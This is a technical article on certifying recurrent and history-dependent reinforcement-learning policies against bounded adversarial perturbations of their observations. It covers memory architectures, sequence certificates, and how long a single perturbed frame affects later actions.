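# Certifying Recurrent and History-Dependent Policies Against Perturbed Observations

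## Policies with memory, perturbed observations and certificates

Robustness certification for policies with memory is the area of machine learning concerned with mathematical proofs about how an agent behaves when its observations have been altered. A policy is the rule an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, uses to choose actions from its observations. Some policies use only the latest observation, while others keep a record of earlier ones because a single camera frame or sensor reading often leaves out something the agent needs, like the speed of a ball or an instruction given a minute ago. An error in one reading can then stay in the record and change an action much later. Most of the research belongs to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns its policy by trial and error from a numerical reward.

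### A decision that depends on the past

A partially observable Markov decision process models an agent with incomplete information. At each time step t, the environment is in a state s_t that the agent cannot observe directly. The agent receives an observation o_t, which depends on the state but may omit or blur parts of it, and takes an action a_t. It then receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s_t and a_t. The agent aims for a high expected return, where the return is the sum of its rewards over an episode (one run of the task), usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

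A small maze shows what goes wrong without memory. A robot starts at the foot of a T-shaped corridor, in the only cell where a signal indicates which arm holds the reward. It then passes through a row of identical cells to the junction, where it has to turn left or right. This T-maze goes back to Bakker (2001) and is still in use. In the version in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025), the observation is four bits: two for the signal, one for the corridor and one for the junction. A correct turn earns +4 and a wrong turn −0.1.

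The robot's observation at the junction is the same whichever way the signal pointed. A memoryless policy, whose action depends only on the current observation, therefore turns correctly in half of all episodes, and its expected reward is (4 − 0.1)/2 = 1.95. A policy that retains the signal receives 4 in every episode.

According to *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019), the last observation generally carries less information about future rewards than the whole history of actions and observations, so an agent needs a history-dependent policy to do as well as possible. Finding an optimal history-dependent policy is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can do it for every problem. Computing even a memoryless policy with random choices is NP-hard, according to *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023).

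A robot can sometimes do without internal memory by using its position to store a signal, for instance by keeping to the left wall after a left signal. The maze in *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) prevents this by holding the player back for a set number of steps and then moving it to the centre of the corridor. In the example here, the corridor is one cell wide, so the robot cannot store the signal in its position.

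### Where a policy keeps its memory

A recurrent neural network carries a vector of fixed length, the hidden state, from one step to the next. Its update is h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t), often with the previous action as a further input, and the policy chooses a_t from h_t. In a plain recurrent network the update is h_t = tanh(W h_{t-1} + U o_t + b), where training sets the matrices W and U and the vector b, and tanh keeps each entry between −1 and 1. A gated network such as the GRU (gated recurrent unit) mixes the old state with a candidate c_t using h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t-1} + z_t ⊙ c_t, where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The network computes the gate z_t from h_{t-1} and o_t. Each entry of the gate lies between 0 and 1, with values near 0 keeping the old entry of the state and values near 1 replacing it with the candidate's. Linear recurrences use the simpler update h_t = A h_{t-1}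 + B o_t and rely on other layers for nonlinearity. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares seven memory architectures, including gated and linear recurrences.

In the maze, the hidden state has to hold one bit, left or right, through the whole corridor. With R possible signals, it has to hold log2 R bits. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) measured how many bits trained networks carried through corridors of up to 80 cells. For a two-way signal, the networks that solved the task held between 1.00 and 1.50 bits, so some stored slightly more than the one bit required, and they held none after the junction. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a chain of T-shaped corridors with a new signal at the start of each, so the agent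 also has to overwrite the old one.

A belief state is the probability distribution over true states given everything the agent has observed and done: b_t(s) = P(s_t = s | o_0, a_0, …, o_t). In the maze, the agent is uncertain only about whether the reward is on the left or the right. Each side has probability 1/2 before the signal. If the signal is reliable, one probability then becomes 1 and the other 0, and they stay there until the turn. An agent can compute the belief step by step with Bayes' rule if it has a model of how states change and how they produce observations. An agent that acts on the belief alone can do as well as one that acts on the full history. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) traces this result to Åström in 1965. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) points out that the belief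 is also more practical to use, because it always has one entry per state while the history gets longer at every step.

The third form of memory is an attention context, in which a transformer keeps encoded versions of past observations. At each step it assigns every stored item v_i a positive weight α_i, with the weights summing to 1, and uses the weighted average Σ α_i v_i. An old item can receive as much weight as a new one, but the transformer cannot use anything that has dropped out of the context window. A window of fixed length k is enough only if the reward depends on no more than the last k steps, and Wang and colleagues sort their tasks by this condition. In a maze with a corridor of 100 cells, the signal drops out of a window of 50 observations before the agent reaches the junction. Linear transformers lie between attention and recurrence because they replace the stored items with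 a hidden state of fixed size. *AGaLiTe* (2023) tests one such design on T-mazes with corridors of up to 200 steps and irrelevant bits in the observations.

### What the adversary may change

An observation perturbation is a bounded change to what the agent observes. The usual formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. In this model, an adversary ν shows the agent ν(s) instead of the full state s, which it would otherwise observe. The substitute must lie in a set B(s) of permitted alternatives. In the paper's experiments, B(s) contains all states whose entries each differ from those of s by at most ε. The agent acts on ν(s), while the environment transitions from the true state s.

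Their example is a car that plans its route from an incorrect satellite position and hits a wall, although the error doesn't change where the car actually is. Very small errors can also cause failure. In the video game Pong, a network trained in the standard way scored a perfect 21 on clean images and −21, the worst possible result, when an attack changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range.

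Ordinary partial observability also allows for noisy observations, but there the noise follows fixed probabilities, whereas the adversary picks the worst case. The model differs as well from the robust Markov decision process, in which the uncertainty lies in the environment's dynamics and the agent observes the true state. For a policy with memory the perturbation applies to the observation: the agent receives o_t + δ_t, and its hidden state becomes h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t + δ_t). (Even in the fully observed setting an optimal memoryless policy need not exist under such an adversary, which is one reason to consider memory at all.)

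The damage an adversary can do depends on the perturbation budget. For example, a robot's only memory might be a running total. At each step it adds the first signal entry and subtracts the second, and at the junction it turns left if the total is positive. A left signal, (1, 0), brings the total to 1, and the corridor cells, which show (0, 0), leave it there. Suppose an adversary can shift each entry by up to 0.05 in either direction. If it can perturb only one step, the total falls to 0.9 at worst and the robot still turns left. If it can perturb every step, the total can lose 0.1 in the first cell and another 0.1 in each of ten corridor cells. The total is then −0.1 at the junction, so the robot turns the wrong way.

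A total budget instead limits perturbations over the whole episode. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) requires that √(Σ ‖δ_t‖²) ≤ B, where ‖δ_t‖ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation at step t. The adversary may divide B among the steps in any way. Against a Pong player, it would concentrate on the moments when the ball is near the paddle. Against the robot with the running total, it does better to spread the budget over many steps, because cancelling the signal in a single cell takes a perturbation of length 0.71, while the eleven small perturbations above have a combined length of only 0.23.

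A guarantee for one kind of budget implies a weaker guarantee for the other. If each perturbation has length at most ε, their total over T steps can reach ε√T, so a guarantee for a total budget B covers a limit of B/√T at every step. Over 100 steps, this per-step limit is a tenth of B.

Adversaries also differ in what they know. An adaptive adversary chooses δ_t using the states, observations and actions so far, while a non-adaptive one chooses its perturbations without that information. The difference matters when there is randomness. If the policy and environment are both deterministic and the adversary knows them, it can compute the whole episode in advance and gains nothing by observing it. Kumar and colleagues must account for adaptation because their agent adds random noise to its own observations, and the adversary can react to the effects of noise from earlier steps. Zhang and colleagues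 consider an adversary that responds only to the current state, and leave adversaries with memory to future work.

### What counts as a certificate

A certificate is a proof that a property holds for every perturbation within the budget. A failed attack is much weaker evidence, since a better attack may exist. Programs that search for certificates are called verifiers, and they return true, false or unknown. In the standard definitions, given by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) in *No Soundness in the Real World*, a verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it returns true, and complete if it returns true whenever the property holds. Papers also describe soundness in terms of false positives or false negatives, depending on what they count as a positive. *FAME* (2026) describes it as the absence of false positives, where a positive is a certified property, while *Adversarial Robustness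 of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes it as the absence of false negatives, where a positive is a violation.

Many verifiers are sound but incomplete, because they compute outer bounds on a network's values instead of the exact range. Suppose that over all allowed perturbations the network's score for "left" exceeds its score for "right" by between 0.1 and 0.8, so the robot always turns left. A verifier that can only establish the wider range from −0.2 to 1.1 must return "unknown", which is not evidence that an attack exists. Exact solvers avoid these inconclusive results, but the problem they solve is NP-complete, so they scale poorly to large networks.

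Even a sound verifier normally proves properties of an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas a deployed network rounds its results. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes out as 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision, and the order of additions can also change the result. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. Because the networks contained deliberate backdoors, the experiment is more a warning about hostile suppliers than an estimate of how often ordinary certificates fail. Bugs in a verifier's code are a simpler risk, and *SoundnessBench* (2024) is a benchmark for finding them.

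### Actions, returns and safe runs

*Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes attackers who may want to change an agent's action, lower its return or lure it into a particular state. A certificate can address any of these goals, but the proofs are quite different.

The most common certificate guarantees that the action does not change. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines this guarantee through the largest ε for which π(s + δ) = π(s) for every perturbation δ of length at most ε. With continuous actions, such as a steering angle, some small change is almost unavoidable, so Zhang and colleagues bound its size instead. For games with a few discrete actions, they used agents trained for the purpose and measured the share of actions they could certify against pixel changes of 1/255. They certified 100% in Pong and Freeway,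 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. In both papers, the policy depends only on the current input.

A second guarantee is a lower bound on the return that holds against any adversary within the budget. A memoryless policy has this guarantee if every action in the episode is certified, because the agent then takes the same actions it would have taken without the attack from the same starting conditions. If some steps lack certificates, a verifier has to follow every action the adversary could cause at those steps. With two possible actions at each of 30 such steps, there are about a billion sequences. Kumar and colleagues avoid this enumeration by bounding the expected return directly. Their bound allows individual actions to change, since a wrong move need not reduce the return, for example in Pong while the ball is moving away.

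A certificate may also guarantee a safe run, in which the true state never enters a forbidden set, such as the positions where a car touches a wall. A bound on expected return does not guarantee safety, because the average can stay high while a few episodes end in a crash. A certificate that actions stay unchanged guarantees safety only if the nominal run, the one without perturbation, is safe. A robot that never leaves the first cell of the maze may be safe but collect no reward. Xu and colleagues therefore treat robustness and safety as separate aims. If perturbations can change the actions, proving safety generally requires a model of the environment as well as the policy, because the same wrong turn may be harmless in one place and cause a collision in another.

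## Why a certificate for each step does not cover a policy with memory

The proof that per-step certificates protect the return of a memoryless policy is a short induction. It rests on five assumptions:

1. The nominal run and the perturbed run start in the same state s_0.
2. The environment is deterministic. The next state is s_{t+1} = D(s_t, a_t), and each state has one clean observation o_t = g(s_t).
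3. The adversary changes only what the agent observes, so the environment moves on from the true state.
4. The action comes from a finite set and depends only on the current observation, a_t = π(o_t).
5. At every step of the nominal run, π(o_t + δ) = π(o_t) for every δ of length at most ε.

Suppose the perturbed run has reached the same state s_t as the nominal run. The clean observation is then o_t in both. In the perturbed run the agent receives o_t + δ_t, but by the certificate it still chooses a_t. The environment applies the same rule in both runs, so both move to the same s_{t+1}. Since both runs begin in s_0, they agree in every state, action and reward. An episode of 100 steps therefore needs only 100 certificates, and none are needed for states the agent never visits.

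Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) object in *ReCePS* that CROP, the per-step method of Wu and colleagues, handles only adversaries that do not adapt. The induction also covers adaptive adversaries, because its certificate holds for every permitted δ_t, whether the adversary fixed it in advance or chose it after watching the whole run. The induction does require the environment to draw the next state from the true state, and the definitions in *ReCePS* are inconsistent about this. The objective function uses the true state s_t, but the definition of a perturbed trajectory draws the next state from the perturbed state s_t + δ_t. Under that definition, the two runs could separate after one step even if no action changed.

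Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, prove a version that covers all starting states. If the robust radius (the largest perturbation that leaves the action unchanged) is at least ε at every state, an adversary with budget ε cannot lower the policy's value from any state. Their network makes the radius easy to bound, because no action's score can change by more than the largest change in any input entry. The action therefore stays the same under perturbations up to half the gap between the two highest scores, so scores of 3.0 and 2.2 give a radius of at least 0.4.

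On four Atari games, with pixel changes of up to 1/255, the same method certified between 99.69% and 100% of actions. The induction requires every action to be certified, and at 99.69%, an episode of 1,000 steps has about three uncertified actions.

### Same action, different hidden state

A policy with memory has a hidden state h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t) and chooses a_t = π(h_t). A per-step certificate fixes h_{t-1} at its clean value, so it proves that π(f(h_{t-1}, o_t + δ)) = a_t only for that value.

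At step 0 this is enough. The agent takes the nominal action and the environment moves to s_1. But many hidden states lead to the same action, so the agent's hidden state is now some h'_0 that generally differs from h_0. At step 1 the agent computes f(h'_0, o_1 + δ_1), while the certificate for step 1 covers f(h_0, o_1 + δ_1). The induction therefore fails at step 1, even though no action has changed and the environment is still in its nominal state.

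A policy with memory is formally a memoryless policy whose input is the pair (h_{t-1}, o_t), but this makes the memory part of the combined system's state. The adversary's changes to the memory are then changes to the state, which the induction does not allow.

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, criticise robustness checks over a single transition for missing this dependence on history. They illustrate the effect with a toy network run for two steps. Its hidden state starts at 0 and updates as h_t = max(0, h_{t-1} + x_t). The inputs are 1 and 2, and each may be off by 1, so h_1 lies between 0 and 2, and h_2 between 1 and 5. A verifier that held h_1 at its clean value of 1 would find h_2 between 2 and 4. A policy that changed its action whenever h_2 fell below 1.5 would therefore pass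 the per-step check at step 2, even though the permitted inputs 0 and 1 give h_2 = 1 and change its action.

### How small deviations add up

Over longer runs, the outcome depends on how fast the memory forgets. Take h_t = a h_{t-1} + o_t, where a without a subscript is a fixed number from 0 to 1. The adversary adds 0.1 to every observation, and the action flips once h is more than 0.5 away from its nominal value. Until the first flip, the true state stays on the nominal run and the clean observations are the same in both runs. The deviation e_t therefore follows e_t = a e_{t-1} + 0.1. Counting the first observation as step 1, this gives

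e_t = 0.1 × (1 + a + a² + … + a^{t-1}),

which equals 0.1 × (1 − a^t)/(1 − a) when a is below 1.

| a | Deviation at step 1 | At step 6 | At step 7 | Limit | First flip | Deviation with clean memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | never | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.197 | 0.198 | 0.2 | never | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.469 | 0.522 | 1.0 | step 7 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | none | step 6 | 0.1 |

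A per-step certificate allows for a deviation of 0.1 in each case, so all four policies pass at every step of the nominal run, but two of them fail within seven steps under the attack. The attack requires no knowledge of the agent, since a sensor that always reads 0.1 too high has the same effect.

The same formula gives the largest perturbation that each policy can withstand. For a run of any length it is 0.5 × (1 − a), which comes to 0.5 for a = 0, 0.25 for a = 0.5 and 0.05 for a = 0.9. With a = 1 there is no such limit for all lengths. Over 100 steps the policy withstands 0.005 per step, and over 1,000 steps a tenth of that. A per-step certificate would give 0.5 every time, which for a = 1 and 100 steps is a hundred times too much. (Contraction, in networks that have it, plays the role of an a below 1.)

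### Certifying the whole sequence

The fix is to let the adversary perturb every observation up to and including the step being certified. If the nominal observations are o_0, …, o_t, a sequence certificate for step t proves that the policy still chooses the nominal action a_t when it receives o_0 + δ_0, …, o_t + δ_t, for all perturbations δ_i of norm at most ε. If every step has such a certificate, and the assumptions about the start, the environment and the adversary still hold, the perturbed run has the same states and actions as the nominal run.

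To prove this, suppose the two runs agree in every state up to s_t and every action before a_t. The clean observations so far are then the o_0, …, o_t in the certificate. The agent has received each of them with a permitted perturbation, so by the certificate it chooses a_t. The environment then moves from s_t to s_{t+1}, and the runs agree for one more step. If the network also takes its own past actions as input, those agree as well.

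The hidden state does not have to stay close to its nominal value for this to work. It may be wrong at every step, provided that all the values it could have lead to the same action. These values form the reachable hidden set, which follows from a recursion:

H_t = { f(h, o_t + δ) : h in H_{t-1}, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }.

The recursion starts from the single initial hidden state. The certificate holds at step t if π(h) = a_t for every h in H_t, and it is enough to check any set containing H_t, such as one from bound propagation. In the scalar example, H_t is an interval that extends e_t to either side of the nominal value. The certificate therefore holds at every step for a = 0 and a = 0.5, up to step 6 for a = 0.9, and up to step 5 for a = 1. Under a total budget, the recursion must also record how much the adversary has used to reach each hidden state.

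Marzari and Marchesini use the same recursion to define robustness for recurrent networks, but their definition tests only the output at the end of the sequence. That suits a network that labels a finished recording, but for an agent every intermediate action matters too. If the adversary can change the action at step 3, the observations from step 4 onwards may come from a different trajectory. A certificate computed along the nominal observations would then apply to inputs that the agent never receives.

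Under these assumptions the check requires no model of the environment. One recorded run supplies the observations, and everything else is a calculation on the network. No model is needed to predict the true state, because equal actions keep it the same as in the recorded run.

### Random dynamics, continuous actions and long runs

With random dynamics, there are many possible nominal runs instead of one. If the environment has three possible outcomes at each step, 20 steps produce about 3.5 billion sequences of outcomes, each with its own observations. The induction still works for any one sequence if we write the next state as D(s_t, a_t, ξ_t), where ξ_t is the random draw, and fix all the draws in advance. If a verifier samples 299 independent runs and certifies every one, we can conclude with 95% confidence that at least 99% of all runs would pass, but there is no guarantee about what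 the adversary can do in the rest.

A memoryless policy escapes this growth, because certificates at every state cover every run through those states. Zhang and colleagues also have a bound for the case in which the action probabilities change slightly. It applies to random environments and random policies:

loss of value ≤ α × (largest total variation distance), with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest absolute reward).

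The total variation distance is the largest change a perturbation can make to the probability of any set of actions, and the bound uses the maximum of this distance over all states and permitted perturbations. If the distance is zero everywhere, the policy loses nothing, but the bound weakens quickly as the distance grows. With γ = 0.99, α is 19,802 times the largest absolute reward, while the value can never fall by more than 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only when the distance stays below about 0.01 at every state.

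The same argument works for a history-dependent policy if we replace the state with the history, but the maximum is then over all histories and all joint perturbations of them. In an environment with 100 states, certifying a memoryless policy requires checking 100 cases, however long the episode is, while the number of histories usually grows exponentially with episode length.

With continuous actions, even a slight change in steering angle separates the two runs immediately. Suppose the error moves a car 2 cm sideways at each step. After 50 steps the car is a metre off its nominal path, and its camera records a scene that may lie far outside any small set around the nominal image. A memoryless controller drifts too, but with memory the drift also enters the hidden state and affects later steering, so a proof has to follow the car and the network together as a closed loop. Rounding the angle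 to whole degrees would make the set of actions finite again, but a small error could still change the action, since an output of 2.49 rounds to 3 if it rises by about 0.01.

Even in the deterministic, discrete case, the certificate has to cover more perturbations with each step. In the one-round version of Pong that Kumar and colleagues used, a frame has 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels and a round typically lasts about 100 steps. A sequence certificate for the last action therefore has to cover joint changes to about 700,000 pixel values, while a certificate that varies only the newest frame has to cover changes to 7,056. Outer bounds on the set of reachable hidden states also tend to loosen from step to step, so a verifier is more likely to return "unknown" late in an episode.

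### Certifying every hidden state at once

A verifier could avoid this bookkeeping by proving the stronger claim that, at each step, the action stays a_t for every possible hidden state and every permitted perturbation of the current observation. This is sound because the content of the memory no longer matters, so the induction works as it does for a memoryless policy. In a plain tanh network, the set of hidden states to search is also bounded.

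Such a proof, however, implies that the policy ignores its memory at that observation, so a policy cannot pass the test at the steps where it needs its memory. For example, a policy that solves the T-maze must turn left at the junction for some hidden states and right for others, so it fails the test there. It can pass in the corridor, where the correct move is forward whatever the signal was.

Experiments by Marzari and Marchesini suggest that a certificate that must hold for every hidden state would often fail elsewhere too. Their agents cross a grid with obstacles and observe only the adjacent cells. For a 4 × 4 grid and a hidden state with four entries, they drew a million hidden states at random from the whole range, and 23.87% of these made the agent choose an action that led to a collision. They also trained a classifier to recognise feasible hidden states, meaning those that the policy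 can produce when it runs. The classifier kept 127,359 of the million, and the collision rate among these was 1.42%, close to the 1.44% given by an exact calculation. On an 8 × 8 grid, the rate was 21.24% for all hidden states and 13.37% for feasible ones. On a 16 × 16 grid, the rates were 4.94% and 0.79%. The gap varies a lot, but on the smallest and largest grids most of the failures came from hidden states that the agent would not meet.

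These figures measure collisions with clean observations and are not direct evidence about perturbed ones. A certificate against an adversary has to cover the whole reachable hidden set, including any states in it that are not feasible. For example, an attack can bring the maze robot's running total to 0.9, a value that no clean run produces and that a perfect feasibility test would discard.

### Stacked frames

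Many game-playing agents have no hidden state. They receive the last K frames as a single input, x_t = (o_{t-K+1}, …, o_t), and are therefore memoryless with respect to x_t. Per-step certificates are still not enough for them.

Certificates for each step are enough if each one lets all K frames vary jointly. A certificate that varies only the newest frame assumes the older ones are clean, just as a per-step certificate for a recurrent policy assumes a clean memory, so it misses the effect of errors in several frames at once. For example, an agent might estimate a ball's speed from two positions recorded 0.1 seconds apart, each of which may be wrong by up to 1 cm. If the older position is clean, the estimate is off by at most 10 cm per second. If both positions are wrong in opposite directions, it can be off by 20 cm per second.

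In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the adversary perturbs each frame once, when it first arrives, and the distortion stays with the frame for as long as the agent keeps it. They reason that an adversary may be able to affect what the agent observes without access to its memory. Their agents for Cart-Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Mountain Car (driving an underpowered car up a hill) use five frames, so each distortion is part of the input to five consecutive decisions.

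The protection a certificate for stacked frames gives depends on how perturbations are measured. If the limit applies to each entry separately, a certificate for the full stack with limit ε covers the joint case directly. If the limit applies to Euclidean length, five frames with perturbations of length ε can produce a stacked perturbation of length ε√5, or about 2.24ε, so the certificate has to cover that length. The same factor affects total Euclidean budgets. A distorted frame stays in the stack for five steps and so appears in five stacked inputs, which means a certificate for a total budget B over those inputs covers only B/√5, or about 0.45B, on the frames themselves.

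Stacking stops the problem from growing with the episode. A Cart-Pole observation has four numbers, so a certificate for five frames covers 20 numbers at both step 10 and step 500. The same is true of a transformer with a fixed context window, though its K is much larger. Once the last distorted frame has left the stack, the agent's input matches the nominal run again, provided that no action changed in the meantime. If one did, the environment may be in a different state, and even clean frames can differ from those of the nominal run.

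## How long one perturbed observation affects a recurrent agent

Perturbation persistence is how strongly, and for how long, a change to one observation affects an agent's later actions. It is measured by comparing a nominal run with a run that adds a perturbation δ only to the observation at step k. The persistence at lag m is the difference between the two runs' actions at step k + m. With discrete actions, this difference can be recorded as whether the actions differ or as the change in each action's probability.

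In the linear memory of the previous section, h_t = a h_{t-1} + o_t, a single perturbation of 0.1 leaves a deviation of 0.1 × a^m after m steps. The deviation under a sustained attack is the sum of the deviations left by each perturbation, so small errors accumulate more when the memory lasts longer.

### Memory and environment as separate routes

One perturbed frame can affect even a memoryless policy's actions for a long time, through the environment. If the frame makes a car change lanes, all later frames come from the new lane, and the car steers differently because of them. In a recurrent policy, the effect can also persist through the hidden state, even while the car is exactly where it would have been without the perturbation.

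Replaying recorded observations isolates the route through memory. The experimenter records a nominal run and feeds its observations to the network again, changing only o_k:

h'_k = f(h_{k-1}, o_k + δ), and h'_t = f(h'_{t-1}, o_t) for every t after k.

This calculation does not involve the environment, so any difference after step k must come from the hidden state. A memoryless policy returns to its nominal action at step k + 1. The opposite experiment isolates the environment's effect by letting the agent take its perturbed action, resetting its hidden state to the clean value, and then letting the environment continue.

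A replay, like a certificate computed along the nominal observations, matches a real run only until the agent's action first changes, and only if the environment is deterministic and the actions are discrete. If the first changed action comes 50 steps after the perturbation, the same change would occur in a real run. If the action already changed at the perturbed frame, a difference 50 steps later shows how the network responds to the replayed observations, not what the agent would do in a real run.

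Ordinary recurrent policies do carry the kind of old information this route needs. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) examined a drone controller with an LSTM (long short-term memory, a gated recurrent network). Linear probes, which are simple models trained to predict a quantity from the hidden state, recovered information no longer available in the current observation. A successful probe does not establish that this information affects the agent's actions. Establishing that requires altering a frame or differentiating the network's output.

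### Recall density

Wang and colleagues did both in their ICML 2026 study of memory in game-playing agents. They built two versions of each of ten small games, with the same rules, states and actions. One version shows everything the agent needs in the current frame, while the other hides part of it. In the fully observable version of CartPole, for example, the agent can see the cart and the pole. In the other version, they vanish after the first step and only arrows for their velocities remain, so the agent has to work out the positions by adding up velocities.

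The seven memory architectures were a GRU, a simplified GRU called the MinGRU, the linear recurrent unit (LRU), a transformer, a linear transformer, a gated delta network and a test-time training layer. The last two both update a matrix of stored associations, and the test-time training layer does so with a small learning step at each observation. The control was a network without memory. On the easy version of Battleship, hiding the results of earlier shots cut the control's average return from 0.70 to 0.20, but the LRU's only from 0.69 to 0.67.

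The fully observable twins are the more useful ones for studying persistence. Since the current frame is sufficient there, any dependence on older frames is unnecessary. To locate such dependence, Wang and colleagues differentiate the network's Q-values, its estimates of the return that would follow each action. Let Q(h_n, a) be the estimate for action a at step n. The influence of observation o_t is

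z(t) = Σ_a ‖∂Q(h_n, a)/∂o_t‖₁,

where the norm adds up the absolute derivatives over all pixels and the sum runs over all actions. The recall density is each observation's share of the total:

δ(t) = z(t) / (z(0) + z(1) + … + z(n)).

This δ is a share, unrelated to the perturbation δ_t. The final measure averages these shares over many runs, with time rescaled to τ = t/n so that runs of different lengths can be averaged together. For agents that learn action probabilities directly, the calculation uses those probabilities instead of Q-values. The derivative with respect to o_t holds all other observations fixed, so, like a replay, it excludes any effect that passes through the environment.

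For the linear memory, if Q is h_n and the run has 30 observations, the influence of o_t is a^{n−t}. The last ten observations then account for 99.9% of the recall density when a = 0.5, 68% when a = 0.9 and a third when a = 1. Multiplying Q by 1,000 would leave these shares unchanged, though every perturbation would have 1,000 times the effect on Q. Recall density shows how an agent's sensitivity is spread over past observations, but not how large it is. It also describes infinitesimal changes, and a network may respond differently to large ones.

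On the fully observable twin of every game, the density was spread over the whole run, although one would expect nearly all of it to lie at the end. Wang and colleagues call this "value smearing". The study's 2025 version tested three recurrent architectures. In the best case, a MinGRU playing CartPole, about half the density still fell on old frames that contained no additional useful information. The networks had a connection that bypasses the memory, so training could have produced a policy that used only the current frame.

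Smearing persisted when they set the discount factor to 0, which leaves only the immediate reward to predict, so the use of old frames to predict distant rewards does not explain it. It also occurred when they replaced their main learning algorithm with DQN, which learns from stored past experience, or with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. With PPO, smearing affected the action probabilities.

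The project page of *Investigating Memory in RL with POPGym Arcade* goes further and describes the agents as memorising noise instead of extracting the state, which gradients cannot establish. In CartPole, an earlier position and velocity help predict the current ones, so an old frame may be redundant without being noise. Relying on redundant frames is still a weakness, because an error in any of them can affect the current decision.

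### Noise in a single frame

Wang and colleagues tested this directly with an LRU agent on CartPole. They recorded the trained policy playing without noise, then added Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to one frame and replayed the sequence. Within the first ten steps after the start, noise in one frame substantially changed later Q-values and, as a result, the agent's preferred action.

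Longer replays gave slightly different results in the two versions of the paper. In the 2025 version, a noisy frame could change the preferred action 50 steps later, but after 100 steps it turned the Q-values negative without changing the action. The 2026 version reports a changed action at both 50 and 100 steps. It also plots Q-values relative to one another, which is the better measure because adding the same amount to every Q-value doesn't change the agent's choice.

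An LRU has a linear update, so the deviation caused by changing its input at one step decays geometrically. If an entry of the state keeps a fraction a of its value at each step, it keeps a^m of the deviation after m steps.

| Fraction kept per step | Left after 10 steps | After 50 | After 100 | Deviation halves every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% | 6.6 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 37% | 69 steps |
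| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 90% | 693 steps |

A changed action after 100 steps therefore suggests that parts of the agent's memory keep well over 90% of their value from one step to the next. In a single linear layer, these percentages don't depend on the size of the perturbation, so the effect's duration should carry over to smaller perturbations better than its strength.

The strength is hard to translate into a perturbation budget. Pixels range from 0 to 1, so the noise typically changed each by as much as its whole range, 255 times the limit of 1/255 in the certification experiments on Atari games. But random changes to different pixels mostly cancel. A small image in this benchmark has 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 values. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of them with weights of equal size w. The noise shifts the score by about w × √49,152, or 222w. An adversary who changes every pixel by 1/255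 in the worst direction shifts it by 49,152w/255, or 193w, which is nearly as much. This comparison is rough because real image encoders are not linear, but it is a reason not to dismiss the result just because the noise is large. The study did not search for worst-case perturbations within a small budget, which would settle the question.

The evidence is also narrow. The main noise results come from individual runs of one architecture on one simple game, with no estimate of how often a random frame changes a later action. The same effect appears in further examples with a GRU and an LRU trained with PPO, and with a linear transformer trained with DQN. The 2025 version describes the experiment as a proof of concept and suggests that stacked frames or a transformer may be harder to contaminate.

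### Image encoder or memory

Noise of this kind might cause an error in the image encoder, before it reaches the memory. The encoder is a separate network that turns each frame into a list of features, and it may produce extreme values for an image unlike any in its training data. The recurrent part would then retain the encoder's error.

Shuffling the first frames of a recorded run, instead of adding noise to one of them, would separate the two explanations. The encoder processes one frame at a time, so it would produce the same features in a different order, and any lasting effect would have to arise in the memory. Shuffling would also test the agent on unusual histories instead of unusual images, which matters for robots moved from a simulator to the real world, where single frames may look familiar although their sequence does not. It would not bring the experiment closer to a small perturbation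 budget, because swapping a frame for one from a different moment can change many pixels by their full range, even if both frames are ordinary.

### How gates delay an effect

In a gated network the fraction kept at each step is not fixed, because the network computes it from the input and the hidden state. An LSTM carries two vectors, which together form its hidden state in the sense used here. The cell state C_t stores information, and the output h_t is the part that the policy reads:

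C_t = F_t ⊙ C_{t-1} + I_t ⊙ tanh(W h_{t-1} + U o_t + b)

h_t = G_t ⊙ tanh(C_t)

The forget gate F_t, the input gate I_t and the output gate G_t have entries between 0 and 1. If an entry of the forget gate is close to 1, the cell keeps its old value and any error in it at the rates in the table above.

The output gate can hide the error in the meantime. Suppose a perturbation changes a cell from 1 to −1. With the output gate at 0.01, the policy receives −0.008 instead of 0.008, which will rarely change an action. When the gate opens to 1, perhaps 80 steps later, the policy receives −0.76 instead of 0.76. Until then, comparing the actions of the perturbed and unperturbed runs would have shown no difference.

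A perturbed observation can also have a delayed effect in networks without an output gate. In the T-maze, a robot that has stored "right" instead of "left" moves through the corridor correctly and errs only at the junction, so the delay is as long as the corridor. No architecture can remove this delay, because any policy that solves the maze must let one early observation determine a much later action.

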